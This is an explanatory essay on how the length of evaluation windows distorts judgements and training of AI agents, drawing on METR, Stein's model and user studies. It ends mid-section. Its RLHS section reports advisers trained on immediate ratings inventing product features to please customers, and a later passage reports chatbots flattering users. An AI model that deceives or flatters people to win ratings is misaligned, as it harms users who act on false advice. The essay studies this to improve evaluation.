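# Choosing evaluation windows for AI agents whose decisions pay off slowly

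## What is an evaluation window, and why does its length change the verdict?

An evaluation window is the time between a decision and the date when an evaluator counts its results. If a shop changes its prices in March and the owner checks the accounts in June, the window is three months. Every judgement of a decision has a window, whether or not anyone chose it. When results arrive slowly, the length of the window can make a good decision look bad or a bad one look good.

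An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions over many steps instead of answering a single question. When an agent runs a business, invests money or advises people, the results of its decisions may take months or years to arrive. Whoever built or bought the agent usually wants to know much sooner whether it is any good. Investors and managers have long had the same problem.

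### Working time, payoff delay and the window

People often confuse three lengths of time when they discuss "long" tasks for AI agents: how long the agent works, how long a decision takes to produce most of its gains or losses (the payoff delay), and how long the evaluator watches (the evaluation window).

These lengths can differ greatly for the same decision. An agent might need ten minutes to recommend a pension fund. The recommendation takes thirty years to succeed or fail, but the firm that sells the advice might ask the customer after a week whether they were satisfied. A programming job can instead take two days, followed by a few minutes of automatic checks that show whether the software runs.

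*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests an agent by having it manage a simulated software company for 500 days, acting week by week. Research projects take days to weeks, revenue arrives on billing cycles, and some mistakes surface only later, when customers leave. The score is the company's cash at the end of the run, so the window for each decision depends on when the agent makes it. A price change has a window of 490 days if made on day 10, but only ten days if made on day 490.

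The best-known measure of AI agents' abilities has a name that invites confusion here. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then gave the tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

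probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the typical time taken by the skilled people who succeeded at the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated this horizon at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure.

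METR describes a time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is. It is not the agent's working time, and METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also excludes any payoff delay, because *t* is measured only until the person finishes the task.

One task in the original set asks for a much faster version of a program that tests trades against past data. It takes a person about eight hours, and a computer can check the result immediately. Choosing which trading strategy to use might take the same person one hour, but a year could pass before anyone knew whether the choice was sound. Measured in skilled-human time, the programming task is still eight times as long as the investment decision. METR also designs its tasks so that a program can score them automatically, which leaves little room for decisions that take a long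 time to prove right or wrong. This suits a measure built to track progress on software and research work, but a long time horizon is not evidence that an agent makes good long-term decisions.

### Four payoff paths

How much the window matters depends on how a decision's gains and losses change over time. For example, an agent running a small online shop might make four decisions. The invented figures below show the running total of profit each decision adds or loses, in thousands of dollars, compared with not making it.

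| Payoff path | Decision | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and lasting | Switch to a cheaper supplier: +2 every month | +2 | +12 | +48 |
| Immediate and fading | Run an advertising campaign: +8, +4, +2, +1, +1, then nothing | +8 | +16 | +16 |
| Cost first, gain later | Rebuild the website: −6 a month for three months, nothing for three, then +3 a month | −6 | −18 | +36 |
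| Gain first, cost later | Cut customer support: +4 a month for six months, then −3 a month as customers leave | +4 | +24 | −30 |

After one month, the advertising campaign looks like the best decision. After six months, the support cuts look best. After 24 months, the supplier decision ranks first and the support cuts rank last, as the only one of the four decisions that has lost money. Each ranking is arithmetically correct for its date.

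A short window gives the correct sign for the supplier's effect but badly understates its size, since one month shows only 2 of the eventual 48. For the advertising campaign, the danger is extrapolating from a short window. An evaluator who multiplied the first month's effect by 24 would expect 192, but the total is 16. A long window adds noise to the campaign's measurement, because all of the campaign's effect has arrived by month five and the next nineteen months add only the effects of other events on the shop's profit.

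For the website and the support cuts, even the sign of the result is wrong if the window is short. The website does not break even until the end of month 12, and the support cuts stay in profit until the end of month 14. An evaluator who waited a full year, which most businesses would consider patient, would find that the website had only broken even and the cuts had earned 6.

A two-year window may also be too short. If the monthly gains continue, the website catches up with the supplier at month 36, with 72 each, and leads from then on. The evaluator can't determine from the figures alone how long the window should be.

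### Why a raw result is not a verdict

The table depends on knowing what the shop would have earned without the agent's change. An evaluator of a real shop doesn't know this and sees only what happened. Suppose profit rose by 10% in the quarter after the agent changed the prices. If the quarter included Christmas, profit might have risen by 15% with the old prices, in which case the change did harm.

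The same goes for other raw results. If an agent's portfolio gained 8% in a year when the whole market gained 12%, its owner made money, but less than if the agent had bought the whole market. A customer who reports being satisfied with an agent's advice might have been just as satisfied after reading a leaflet.

To judge the decision, the evaluator needs a benchmark, an estimate of what would have happened without the decision. (AI researchers also use the word for a set of test tasks.) The measured effect is the actual result minus the benchmark's result over the same window. For an investment, the benchmark might be a market index. For a shop, it might be the profits of similar shops, or the behaviour of a randomly chosen group of customers who never saw the new prices. Random choice has a large advantage because a holiday or a recession affects both groups alike, so its effect cancels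 out in the subtraction. Many of the most important decisions, such as whether to enter a new market, happen only once and have no such comparison group.

"Without the decision" also needs defining, because the alternative could be doing nothing, following a simple rule or hiring a person. The results of Chen and colleagues show that the choice of alternative can change the verdict. Agents built on three models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) made money in their best runs, finishing with more than the $1 million they had started with. But a program that followed fixed rules, without a language model, ended with more cash than any of the agents. An owner who could have used those rules instead was therefore worse off with the agents.

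### Truncation, noise and benchmark error

Even with a sensible benchmark, the measured effect differs from the one the evaluator wants to know. The gap has three parts:

measured effect = full effect − effect still to come + noise + benchmark error

Truncation means leaving out every result that arrives after the window closes. If we take 24 months as the whole life of the website project, its full effect is +36. An evaluator who stops at six months measures −18 and misses the +54 that arrives later.

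Noise is the part of the result that comes from chance events, such as a postal strike, a warm winter or a rival's bankruptcy. A longer window includes more of these events. Noise raises some results and lowers others, so averaging over many similar decisions reduces it.

Benchmark error is a mistake in the estimate of what would have happened anyway. If the evaluator's figure for the shop's ordinary profit is too low by 1 each month, every decision gets undeserved credit of 1 after a month and 24 after two years, which is more than the advertising campaign ever earned. Finance researchers use the term "bad-model problem" for cases where such errors are mistaken for real effects, and the problem gets worse as the window lengthens.

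Collecting more data, the usual response to an uncertain measurement, helps with only one of these errors. An evaluator who watched a thousand shops for one month after each had rebuilt its website would get a very precise figure, close to −6, for a project worth +36. Adding more shops would not bring the figure closer to +36, nor would it correct a benchmark that is wrong in the same direction for every shop.

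A longer window reduces truncation but tends to increase the other two errors. No single length is right for every decision. The advertising campaign needs about five months and the website at least two years. The evaluator also has to choose the length before knowing which path a decision will follow, which is part of what the evaluation is meant to find out.

### Ranking an agent and training one

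The harm a badly chosen window does depends on how the evaluator uses the score. If the evaluator only ranks finished agents, for instance to decide which to buy, the score doesn't change how the agents behave, and the worst outcome is that the buyer picks the wrong one.

A short window can change the ranking of agents only if they differ in the kind of decision they favour. If all the candidates invest about equally in the future, cutting off later results lowers their scores by similar amounts and the ranking stays the same. If one agent rebuilds websites and another cuts customer support, a six-month window can reverse the ranking. The buyer can at least re-evaluate the agents a year later and switch.

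By then, though, the agents on sale will have changed. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its list of measured models in August 2025, and by April 2026 it had added four successors from the same line. With a two-year window, evaluators could judge a model carefully, but few people would still want to buy it by the time they finished. Evaluators who rank agents therefore have a practical reason to keep windows short, apart from noise and benchmark error.

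The other use of a score is to shape what an agent does. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, the developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts it so that the actions that scored well become more likely. Under a six-month window, cutting customer support scores +24 every time. The score leaves out the customers who leave in month seven, so training makes the cuts more likely in every shop the agent goes on to run. Checking the accounts again a year later would reveal the damage, but changing the agent would take more training with a different score.

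Noise does less harm in training than in ranking because training averages over many attempts. Averaging doesn't remove truncation and benchmark error, which bias results in the same direction each time, so these do more harm in training.

Instructions can have a similar effect. An agent told to maximise profit by 30 June has a reason to make the support cuts in January, however it was trained. This is much easier to fix, since the owner can rewrite the instruction in a minute.

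Developers have their own reasons to train on quick results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

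METR's latest tests partly fit that account. Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But an expert can judge such a design without waiting months for its consequences, so the result is more relevant to tasks where success is ill-defined than to tasks where success takes a long time to show.

A score meant to rank agents can also be used to train them. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the time horizon that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. If a developer trains on a six-month business test that someone else wrote to compare agents, the test's closing date becomes part of what the next agents learn from.

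## How do short windows reward short-sighted decisions?

Suppose an agent running a business can open a second warehouse. The project costs 30 a month for six months, in thousands of dollars, and then brings in 20 a month. From month 6 onward, the running total after *T* months is

total = −180 + 20 × (*T* − 6)

The total is lowest at month 6, when the business has spent 180 and earned nothing. It is still −60 at month 12. The project breaks even at month 15 and is 180 ahead at month 24.

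An evaluator who stops at month 12 records a loss of 60 on a project that brings in twice its cost by the end of the second year. An agent that did nothing would score zero and rank higher. The agent in the earlier shop example that cut customer support would rank higher still, because the cuts had earned 6 by month 12 and lost money only later. A 12-month window therefore favours myopic agents, which prefer early results to larger later ones.

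### The end-of-window effect

Lengthening the window to 24 months would capture the warehouse's gain of 180, but only if the agent starts building on the first day. Most tests stop measuring all decisions on the same date, so a warehouse started later has less time to produce a gain.

| Project starts after month | Months left | Effect on the score at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | +180 |
| 6 | 18 | +60 |
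| 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −60 |
| 18 | 6 | −180 |
| 21 | 3 | −90 |

The warehouse is an equally good investment in every row. Yet any start after month 9 lowers the score, so an agent maximizing its score would stop building with 15 months left. The end-of-window effect is this fall in the measured value of long-term investment as the closing date nears. The effect is largest for a start after month 18, when the window includes all of the project's costs and none of its income. Later starts lower the score less only because some of the costs also fall outside the window.

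If the test is extended to 60 months, the last month when an agent can invest and still break even before the test ends moves from month 9 to month 45. The final 15 months are still too late to invest, but they now make up a quarter of the test instead of more than half. A project that takes over five years to break even still can't do so within the test, no matter when the agent starts it.

The same effect favors decisions that make money at first and lose it later. The support cuts stay in profit for 14 months, so in a 24-month test, making them after month 10 raises the score, while building warehouses that late lowers it. CEO-BENCH also has a fixed end date.

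### Selection and incentive

A short window can produce myopic agents in two ways, and they need different remedies.

One way is through selection, which can happen even if the agents don't react to being evaluated. Suppose one agent opens the warehouse in the first month and another never invests, and neither knows it is being evaluated. At month 12 the agent that never invests is 60 ahead, so the buyer chooses it. A developer who compares several versions of an agent and keeps the top scorer makes the same mistake. If this happens in every round of development, the agents can become steadily more short-sighted without anyone intending it.

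An evaluation window can also act as an incentive, changing what an agent does through its instructions or its training. A developer who trains a chatbot on the ratings that users give right after each answer is using a window of minutes, whether or not the chatbot has any concept of a window.

Keeping the closing date secret, or drawing it at random, makes it harder for an agent to time its spending, but does much less to keep short-sighted agents from being selected. If the secret date is month 12, the agent that never invests still wins by 60.

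Selection and incentive also require different evidence. To look for selection, an evaluator can rank the same agents at month 12 and month 24 and see whether the order changes. To test for incentive, the evaluator would give one agent the same business several times with different closing dates.

### Stein's model: seeing through the score is not enough

An evaluator who understands this might mark down every score to account for the investment that agents have probably skipped. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) studied the equivalent correction in the stock market. He showed that managers who cared about their share price could be short-sighted even if investors saw through inflated profits. Many economists at the time had argued that such managers would have no reason to be short-sighted, since investors wouldn't be fooled.

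In the model, a firm has "natural" earnings, which it would report if its managers did nothing to inflate them:

natural earnings = *z* + *v*

The lasting part, *z*, drifts up or down a little each period, while *v* is noise that disappears after one period. Nobody can observe the two parts separately. Managers can add an amount *b* to this period's earnings by skipping worthwhile investments, which costs the firm *c*(*b*) in the next period:

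reported earnings = natural earnings + *b* − *c*(last period's *b*)

The first dollar borrowed from the future in this way costs 1 + *r* next period, where *r* is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more because managers give up their weakest projects first, then better ones. The firm is worth most when *b* is zero. Investors see the reported earnings but not *b*.

Managers care about long-run earnings and also about today's share price. Stein represents this by having them sell a fraction π of their shares each period and keep the rest. A high π can also stand for the risk of a takeover or the need to raise money by issuing shares. Investors forecast future earnings from past ones and give the latest figure a weight of α. An extra dollar of earnings today therefore raises the forecast for every later period by α dollars, which adds α/*r* to the value of the firm's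 shares. Managers inflate earnings until the gain from one more dollar equals its cost:

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / *r*]

The left side, *c*′(*b*), is next period's cost of the last dollar borrowed. It equals one plus the hurdle rate, the return a project must offer before managers will fund it. If π is zero, the hurdle rate is *r*, and managers fund every project that is worth funding. In an invented example where shareholders require 10%, managers sell 5% of their shares and α is 0.2, the hurdle rate is about 27%. If the latest earnings are a better guide to the future and α is 0.5, the hurdle rate rises to about 45%, and managers turn down a project that would return 40%.

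Investors in the model know this, so they work out how much managers inflate earnings and subtract it. Their valuations are right on average, but each manager must keep inflating to avoid having the firm undervalued. Suppose investors expect every firm to inflate its earnings by 5. A manager who stops reports 5 less, and investors, who can't see the change, still subtract 5 and undervalue the firm. If investors trusted every firm and subtracted nothing, each manager would gain by inflating. Stein compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

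An evaluator who knows that agents inflate their profit before the window closes might subtract a standard amount from every agent's score. This may make the scores more accurate on average, but developers still gain by building short-sighted agents, because a patient agent loses the same amount and has no inflated profit to offset it.

Stein's model assumes that managers can skip investments only because investors can't see them do it, and Stein expected highly visible spending, such as a new factory, to be the safest from cuts. This assumption fits AI agents less well, because evaluators can usually read a log of everything an agent did. However, a log doesn't mark which costs are investments. Stein's examples of hidden investment include extra attention to clients and low prices that win loyal customers. In a log, as in a company's accounts, both could look like ordinary costs or weak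 sales.

Stein also warned that managers may be investing too little even though share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment. Some economists took those rises as evidence against underinvestment. But if managers demand a 45% return, any project they announce is likely to be excellent, and investors are right to welcome the news. Similarly, an agent whose investments nearly all succeed may be turning down many others that were worth making.

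There is a case for short windows too. Economists more worried about wasteful managers argued that stock market pressure stops them from spending shareholders' money on pet projects. An evaluator who always waits for the long run gives an agent room to waste money while promising future profits. Stein answered that outsiders can't cut only the bad projects when managers know more than the outsiders do. That seems true of AI agents too, at least for spending whose purpose the evaluator can't judge from the log.

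### Evidence from executives and scientists

Many finance executives say they would give up good investments to look better on a particular date. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed executives at 401 American firms in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Most of the analysis covers the 312 firms they could identify as public.

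About 80% of these executives said their firm might cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like to meet an earnings target. Some 55% said it might delay a new project, even if that sacrificed a little value. They were less willing to change how the firm reported its results, with only 8% saying it might change its accounting assumptions. To make earnings smoother, 78% would give up some value.

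In the survey, the executives also considered a project that would return 16% at a firm whose cost of capital was 12%. The project was worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the firm would still exactly meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss by 10 cents.

That number fell to 52% when the firm was going to miss by 50 cents anyway. The researchers had expected it to recover, because there was no longer a target to protect. The executives seem to have cared about how far they missed the target as well as whether they missed it. If AI developers behave similarly, replacing a pass mark with a continuous score would not remove the pressure to cut investment.

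These are statements about hypothetical choices, and only about one in ten of the executives approached took part. But some interviewees described real cases. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports that one prominent firm had enough money for four valuable long-term projects but went ahead with only two, because its finance chief was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

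But the survey doesn't show that the stock market is the cause. Graham and colleagues also surveyed 46 private firms, which have no publicly traded shares. 86% said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% said they might delay a project, both slightly higher than the shares among public firms. Stein's model can't explain those answers if the share price is the only measure that matters. Private firms were much more likely than public ones to say that they met earnings targets to avoid breaking the terms of their loans, so they too had an outsider, the lender, checking their results.

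Research funding offers evidence of what people actually did. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with scientists supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. HHMI supported scientists for five years at a time and was lenient at the first review. The NIH typically gave three-year grants for specified projects and was less forgiving of failure. The NIH-funded scientists in the comparison had won prizes early in their careers, and the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike. They then tracked both groups' work before and after the HHMI appointments.

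HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to more failures, with the scientists publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, their failures probably wouldn't have increased too. The increase in both looks more like the result of scientists taking bigger risks.

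The study doesn't show how much of this came from the longer reviews. HHMI also funded people instead of projects, gave them more freedom and generous resources, had eminent scientists comment on their work, and kept funding them for two years after deciding not to renew. Any of these could encourage risk-taking. The weighting also can't account for qualities that HHMI's selectors noticed but the study's researchers couldn't measure. The results support a package of patience, freedom and tolerance for failure, but lengthening the window alone might not have the same effect.

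### Are language-model agents patient?

An AI agent has no career to protect, and it may not share people's preference for getting money sooner. Two recent experiments adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two, to test whether language models would wait for a larger reward.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested eight models on a task with 20 steps. At each step, the agent could take one point and stop, or keep waiting to receive two points at the end. Agents took the early point in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or about 17%. In some runs, the agent was told to act as a child or as someone who craved sweets, and in others it could see what other agents were doing.

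*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 19,200 runs. The agent waited to the end in about 76% of them. When the researchers removed both the character's age and its craving from the instructions, the agent waited in nearly all runs. Most of the apparent impatience therefore came from the model playing an impatient character as instructed. Requiring the agent to question itself before each choice didn't help. It waited in 74% of those runs, compared with 78% when the questions were optional.

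The models in both experiments were small or old by late 2026 standards, and the task was very simple. No real time passed, waiting had no drawback and the larger reward was certain. More importantly for evaluation windows, the larger reward arrived before the test ended. An agent that cared only about its score would wait for the second marshmallow but refuse to build the warehouse after month 9. Passing this test shows that an agent can wait for a reward that counts toward its score, but doesn't show whether it will invest for a reward that arrives after scoring ends.

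In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline for judging the result. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time.

The strongest models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the smaller sum in 95–100% of these cases. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose it only about half the time, apparently because the order of the options influenced it more than the deadline did. The researchers counted the smaller sum as the coherent answer, which is reasonable if the user really needs the money by the deadline. But if the deadline is only when an evaluator stops counting, the same answer is an example of the end-of-window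 effect. This suggests that more capable models follow deadlines better and so may be more affected by a badly chosen one.

They don't seem to start out impatient. On a standard questionnaire that asks people to choose between money now and more money later, Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated discount rates three to eight times lower for language models than for people. The usual formula for such choices is

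value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

For people, the daily discount rate *k* was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. For the models it was below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87. The models' preference was not stable, though. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model discount delayed rewards more and a somewhat larger one discount them less.

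These were all hypothetical choices, not decisions an agent made while running a business. A more direct test would give the same agent the warehouse decision at month 12 of a simulated business in two runs, changing only the end date in its instructions. Building the warehouse would lower its score by 60 if the test ended at month 24 and raise it by 660 if the test ended at month 60. If the agent built only with the later end date, the difference would come from the incentive rather than selection, because both runs would use the same agent.

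## Do ratings given right after AI advice match how the advice turns out?

When someone rates a chatbot's advice straight after reading it, the evaluation window is a few minutes long and none of the results have arrived, so the rating is a guess about how the advice will turn out. In the warehouse example, the score at month 12 left out later income but included money the business had already spent and earned. An immediate rating of advice often includes nothing that has happened outside the conversation.

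Such guesses would still be useful if they were accurate. One experiment suggests that they can be, but that they stop matching how the advice turns out when a developer trains the adviser to get higher ratings.

### Advisers trained to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise customers in three simulated settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and an online course platform. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The listings left some features unspecified, and only the adviser could see the rest, so the customer had to ask about them.

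Each customer also had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers defined the "true utility" of the visit by what the customer ended up with:

- If the customer buys nothing, utility is 0.
- If the customer buys something that fails the requirement, utility is −1.
- If the purchase meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price among the options that meet it, divided by the price paid.

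In one example, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores about 0.77 because the customer overpaid. A set without 8K scores −1 at any price.

The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from evaluators who compare pairs of responses. Here a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customers and the evaluators. It talked to the advisers of two stores and then chose the store with the better service. To check the model's choices, the researchers showed each of ten of the shopping scenarios to 30 people. In all ten, the model chose the same store as the majority.

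During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. One adviser finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. In the television example, an adviser trained this way told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The gap between satisfaction and utility also grew in the restaurant and course settings.

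The damage depended on the training method. The adviser that ended at −0.71 was trained on scores for new answers it generated throughout training. When the researchers trained the same model on a fixed set of comparisons instead, it ended at −0.51. The effects also spread beyond shopping. After one model trained only on marketplace conversations, its accuracy on a test of recognising made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%.

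### A forecast that the adviser can influence

Truncation alone doesn't explain these results. A person rating advice fills in the missing results with a forecast, and the forecast rests largely on what the adviser has just told them. Liang and colleagues contrasted two quantities, which in words are:

immediate rating = the utility the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation

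hindsight rating = the utility of the user's decision, given an outcome that the adviser's words can't change

An adviser can raise the immediate rating by finding a better television or by making a poor one sound better. The second is often easier, and if no television in the shop meets the requirement, it is the only way to please a customer who wants to buy one. An adviser trained on such ratings can therefore learn to invent features even if nobody intended it to deceive.

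Unlike the investors in Stein's model, the simulated customers don't seem to have corrected for exaggeration. A real customer who kept returning to the same shop might learn to do so, but people get little practice at many important decisions, such as choosing a pension or a degree.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their trained advisers on 200 people in the United States. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

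| Adviser trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two advisers' ratings differed by only 0.05, which was tiny compared with the variation between participants. After the outcome, they differed by more than a point. An evaluator who used only the first rating would have judged the advisers equal or slightly preferred the worse one.

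The second adviser's average rating hardly changed once the outcomes were known, and customers' first ratings were correlated with true utility. When similar people answered the same question about the adviser trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

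The experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how large the problem is in practice. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the task took about five minutes, so the payoff delay was very short. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. But a longer delay would seem to make the problem worse, since people may not discover for decades that they have the wrong pension, whereas they would notice the wrong television that evening.

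Chatbots can also earn good ratings by flattering users. Stanford (2026) summarised a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed what users had done in disputes with other people, even when the behaviour was harmful or illegal. The users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable chatbots. A developer who trained a model on those preferences would reward flattery.

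### Rating a simulated outcome

Asking for ratings later could fix the problem, but it slows training and means letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation instead. After the conversation, the simulated customer makes a decision, and a language model generates a plausible outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback, and the developer then trains the adviser on that feedback in the usual way.

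With this change, the adviser that had scored −0.71 on true utility scored +0.18. Its satisfaction rating was 0.41, less than half the flattering version's, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have rejected the better adviser.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser told the customer, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, and random mistakes largely average out over thousands of training conversations. To test this, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the adviser's own model, which is a tenth of the size and predicts outcomes less well. True utility fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.12.

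This argument holds only if the simulator is independent of the adviser's claims. If the simulator is given the conversation and treats the adviser's claim that television B has 8K resolution as fact, it will simulate a happy customer whether or not the claim is true. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. That is simple when a table of product features exists. For career advice, the conversation may be the only description of the user's situation, so removing the adviser's influence without also removing the facts is harder.

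Independence also doesn't correct errors that always go in the same direction, which, like benchmark error, don't average out. Suppose a simulator underestimates how often cheap televisions break. The adviser can't make that error any larger, but it will still learn to recommend cheap televisions, because they do well in every simulation. The settings in the study gave the simulator few chances to make such errors, because the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a listed feature. That can be looked up, unlike whether a change of career will work out.

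There is also the question of how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose each period's results count for γ times as much as those of the period before, where γ is below 1. If the evaluator sees *N* periods of outcomes, then the error in comparing two advisers is at most

γ^(*N* + 1) × the largest difference there could be between them

With monthly periods and γ = 0.9, a year of hindsight limits the error to 25% of that largest difference. With γ = 0.99, which suits someone who cares almost as much about next year as about this one, the limit is 88%, so the bound guarantees very little. The bound also assumes that the outcomes shown are correct. Simulating the outcomes removes the adviser's influence over the rating, but if the simulation covers too short a period, the rating still misses later consequences.

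### Follow-ups that changed the size of an effect

Results vary more widely in studies of real users. Many of these studies use an early measure other than a rating, such as mood, speed or marks, but the question is still whether that measure matches later outcomes.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 British adults each talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. The researchers combined several questionnaires into a well-being score, which they measured before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

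Right after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. The difference was small but statistically significant. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator who used a half-hour window would have concluded that AI advice does slight harm compared with a chat about hobbies. The early measure made the advice look worse than it did later, whereas the shoppers' first ratings had been too favorable. The early gap may have appeared because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

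The trial also shows that later ratings can be badly misleading without a comparison group. About 76% of the people given personal advice said they had followed it. On a five-point scale of whether the advice had made them feel better, they answered about one point higher than those who hadn't followed it. This gap doesn't show that the personal advice helped, because it was just as large in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives anyway, or may tend to give the answer they think researchers want.

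Two to three weeks is a reasonable window for advice about sleep but short for advice about changing careers. Participants said they followed even high-stakes advice, which included advice on major career and relationship decisions, more than 60% of the time. Some of those decisions probably hadn't helped or hurt them by the follow-up. The trial may therefore have found no difference because the advice didn't affect well-being, or because the effect hadn't appeared yet. The trial also covered only one conversation per person and filtered out harmful advice.

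*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of programmers, had a longer follow-up and found a much larger early effect. It examined 806 open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. Projects weren't assigned the tool at random, so the study used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in each adopting project and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that hadn't adopted the tool. If adopters went from 1,000 to 1,500 new lines of code a month while the others went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect would be 300 lines. The method removes trends that affect both groups, but it assumes that both would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

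In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but after two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by an average of 30%, and a measure of how hard the code was to understand rose by 42%. Both increases were still present six months after adoption.

An evaluator who stopped after a month would have reported an enormous gain in speed. At six months, the same evaluator would have found that the gain had shrunk to about zero, though not reversed, and that the code looked harder to maintain. Whether the tool was still beneficial overall depends on how the value of the early burst of code compares with the harm from the extra complexity, and the study doesn't measure the two on a common scale.

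The finding about speed is also better supported than the one about quality. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, and the early burst appeared in both. But one method showed no significant change in warnings or complexity, and the researchers advised caution about those results.

It isn't certain why the gain in speed faded. More complex code slows later work, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They thought many developers had probably grown frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects that were still adjusting their Cursor settings kept some of their speed. An evaluator who sees an agent's benefits fade should therefore check whether people are still using it. The figures also come from the tools of 2024 and early 2025, and they shouldn't be applied to current agents, which are far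 more capable.

### A follow-up that reversed the sign

The clearest reversal comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with different kinds of help. Some classes used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints but not the full answer. The tutor's instructions also included correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. The remaining classes had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without any help.

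| Type of help | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor that gives hints | +127% | No significant difference |

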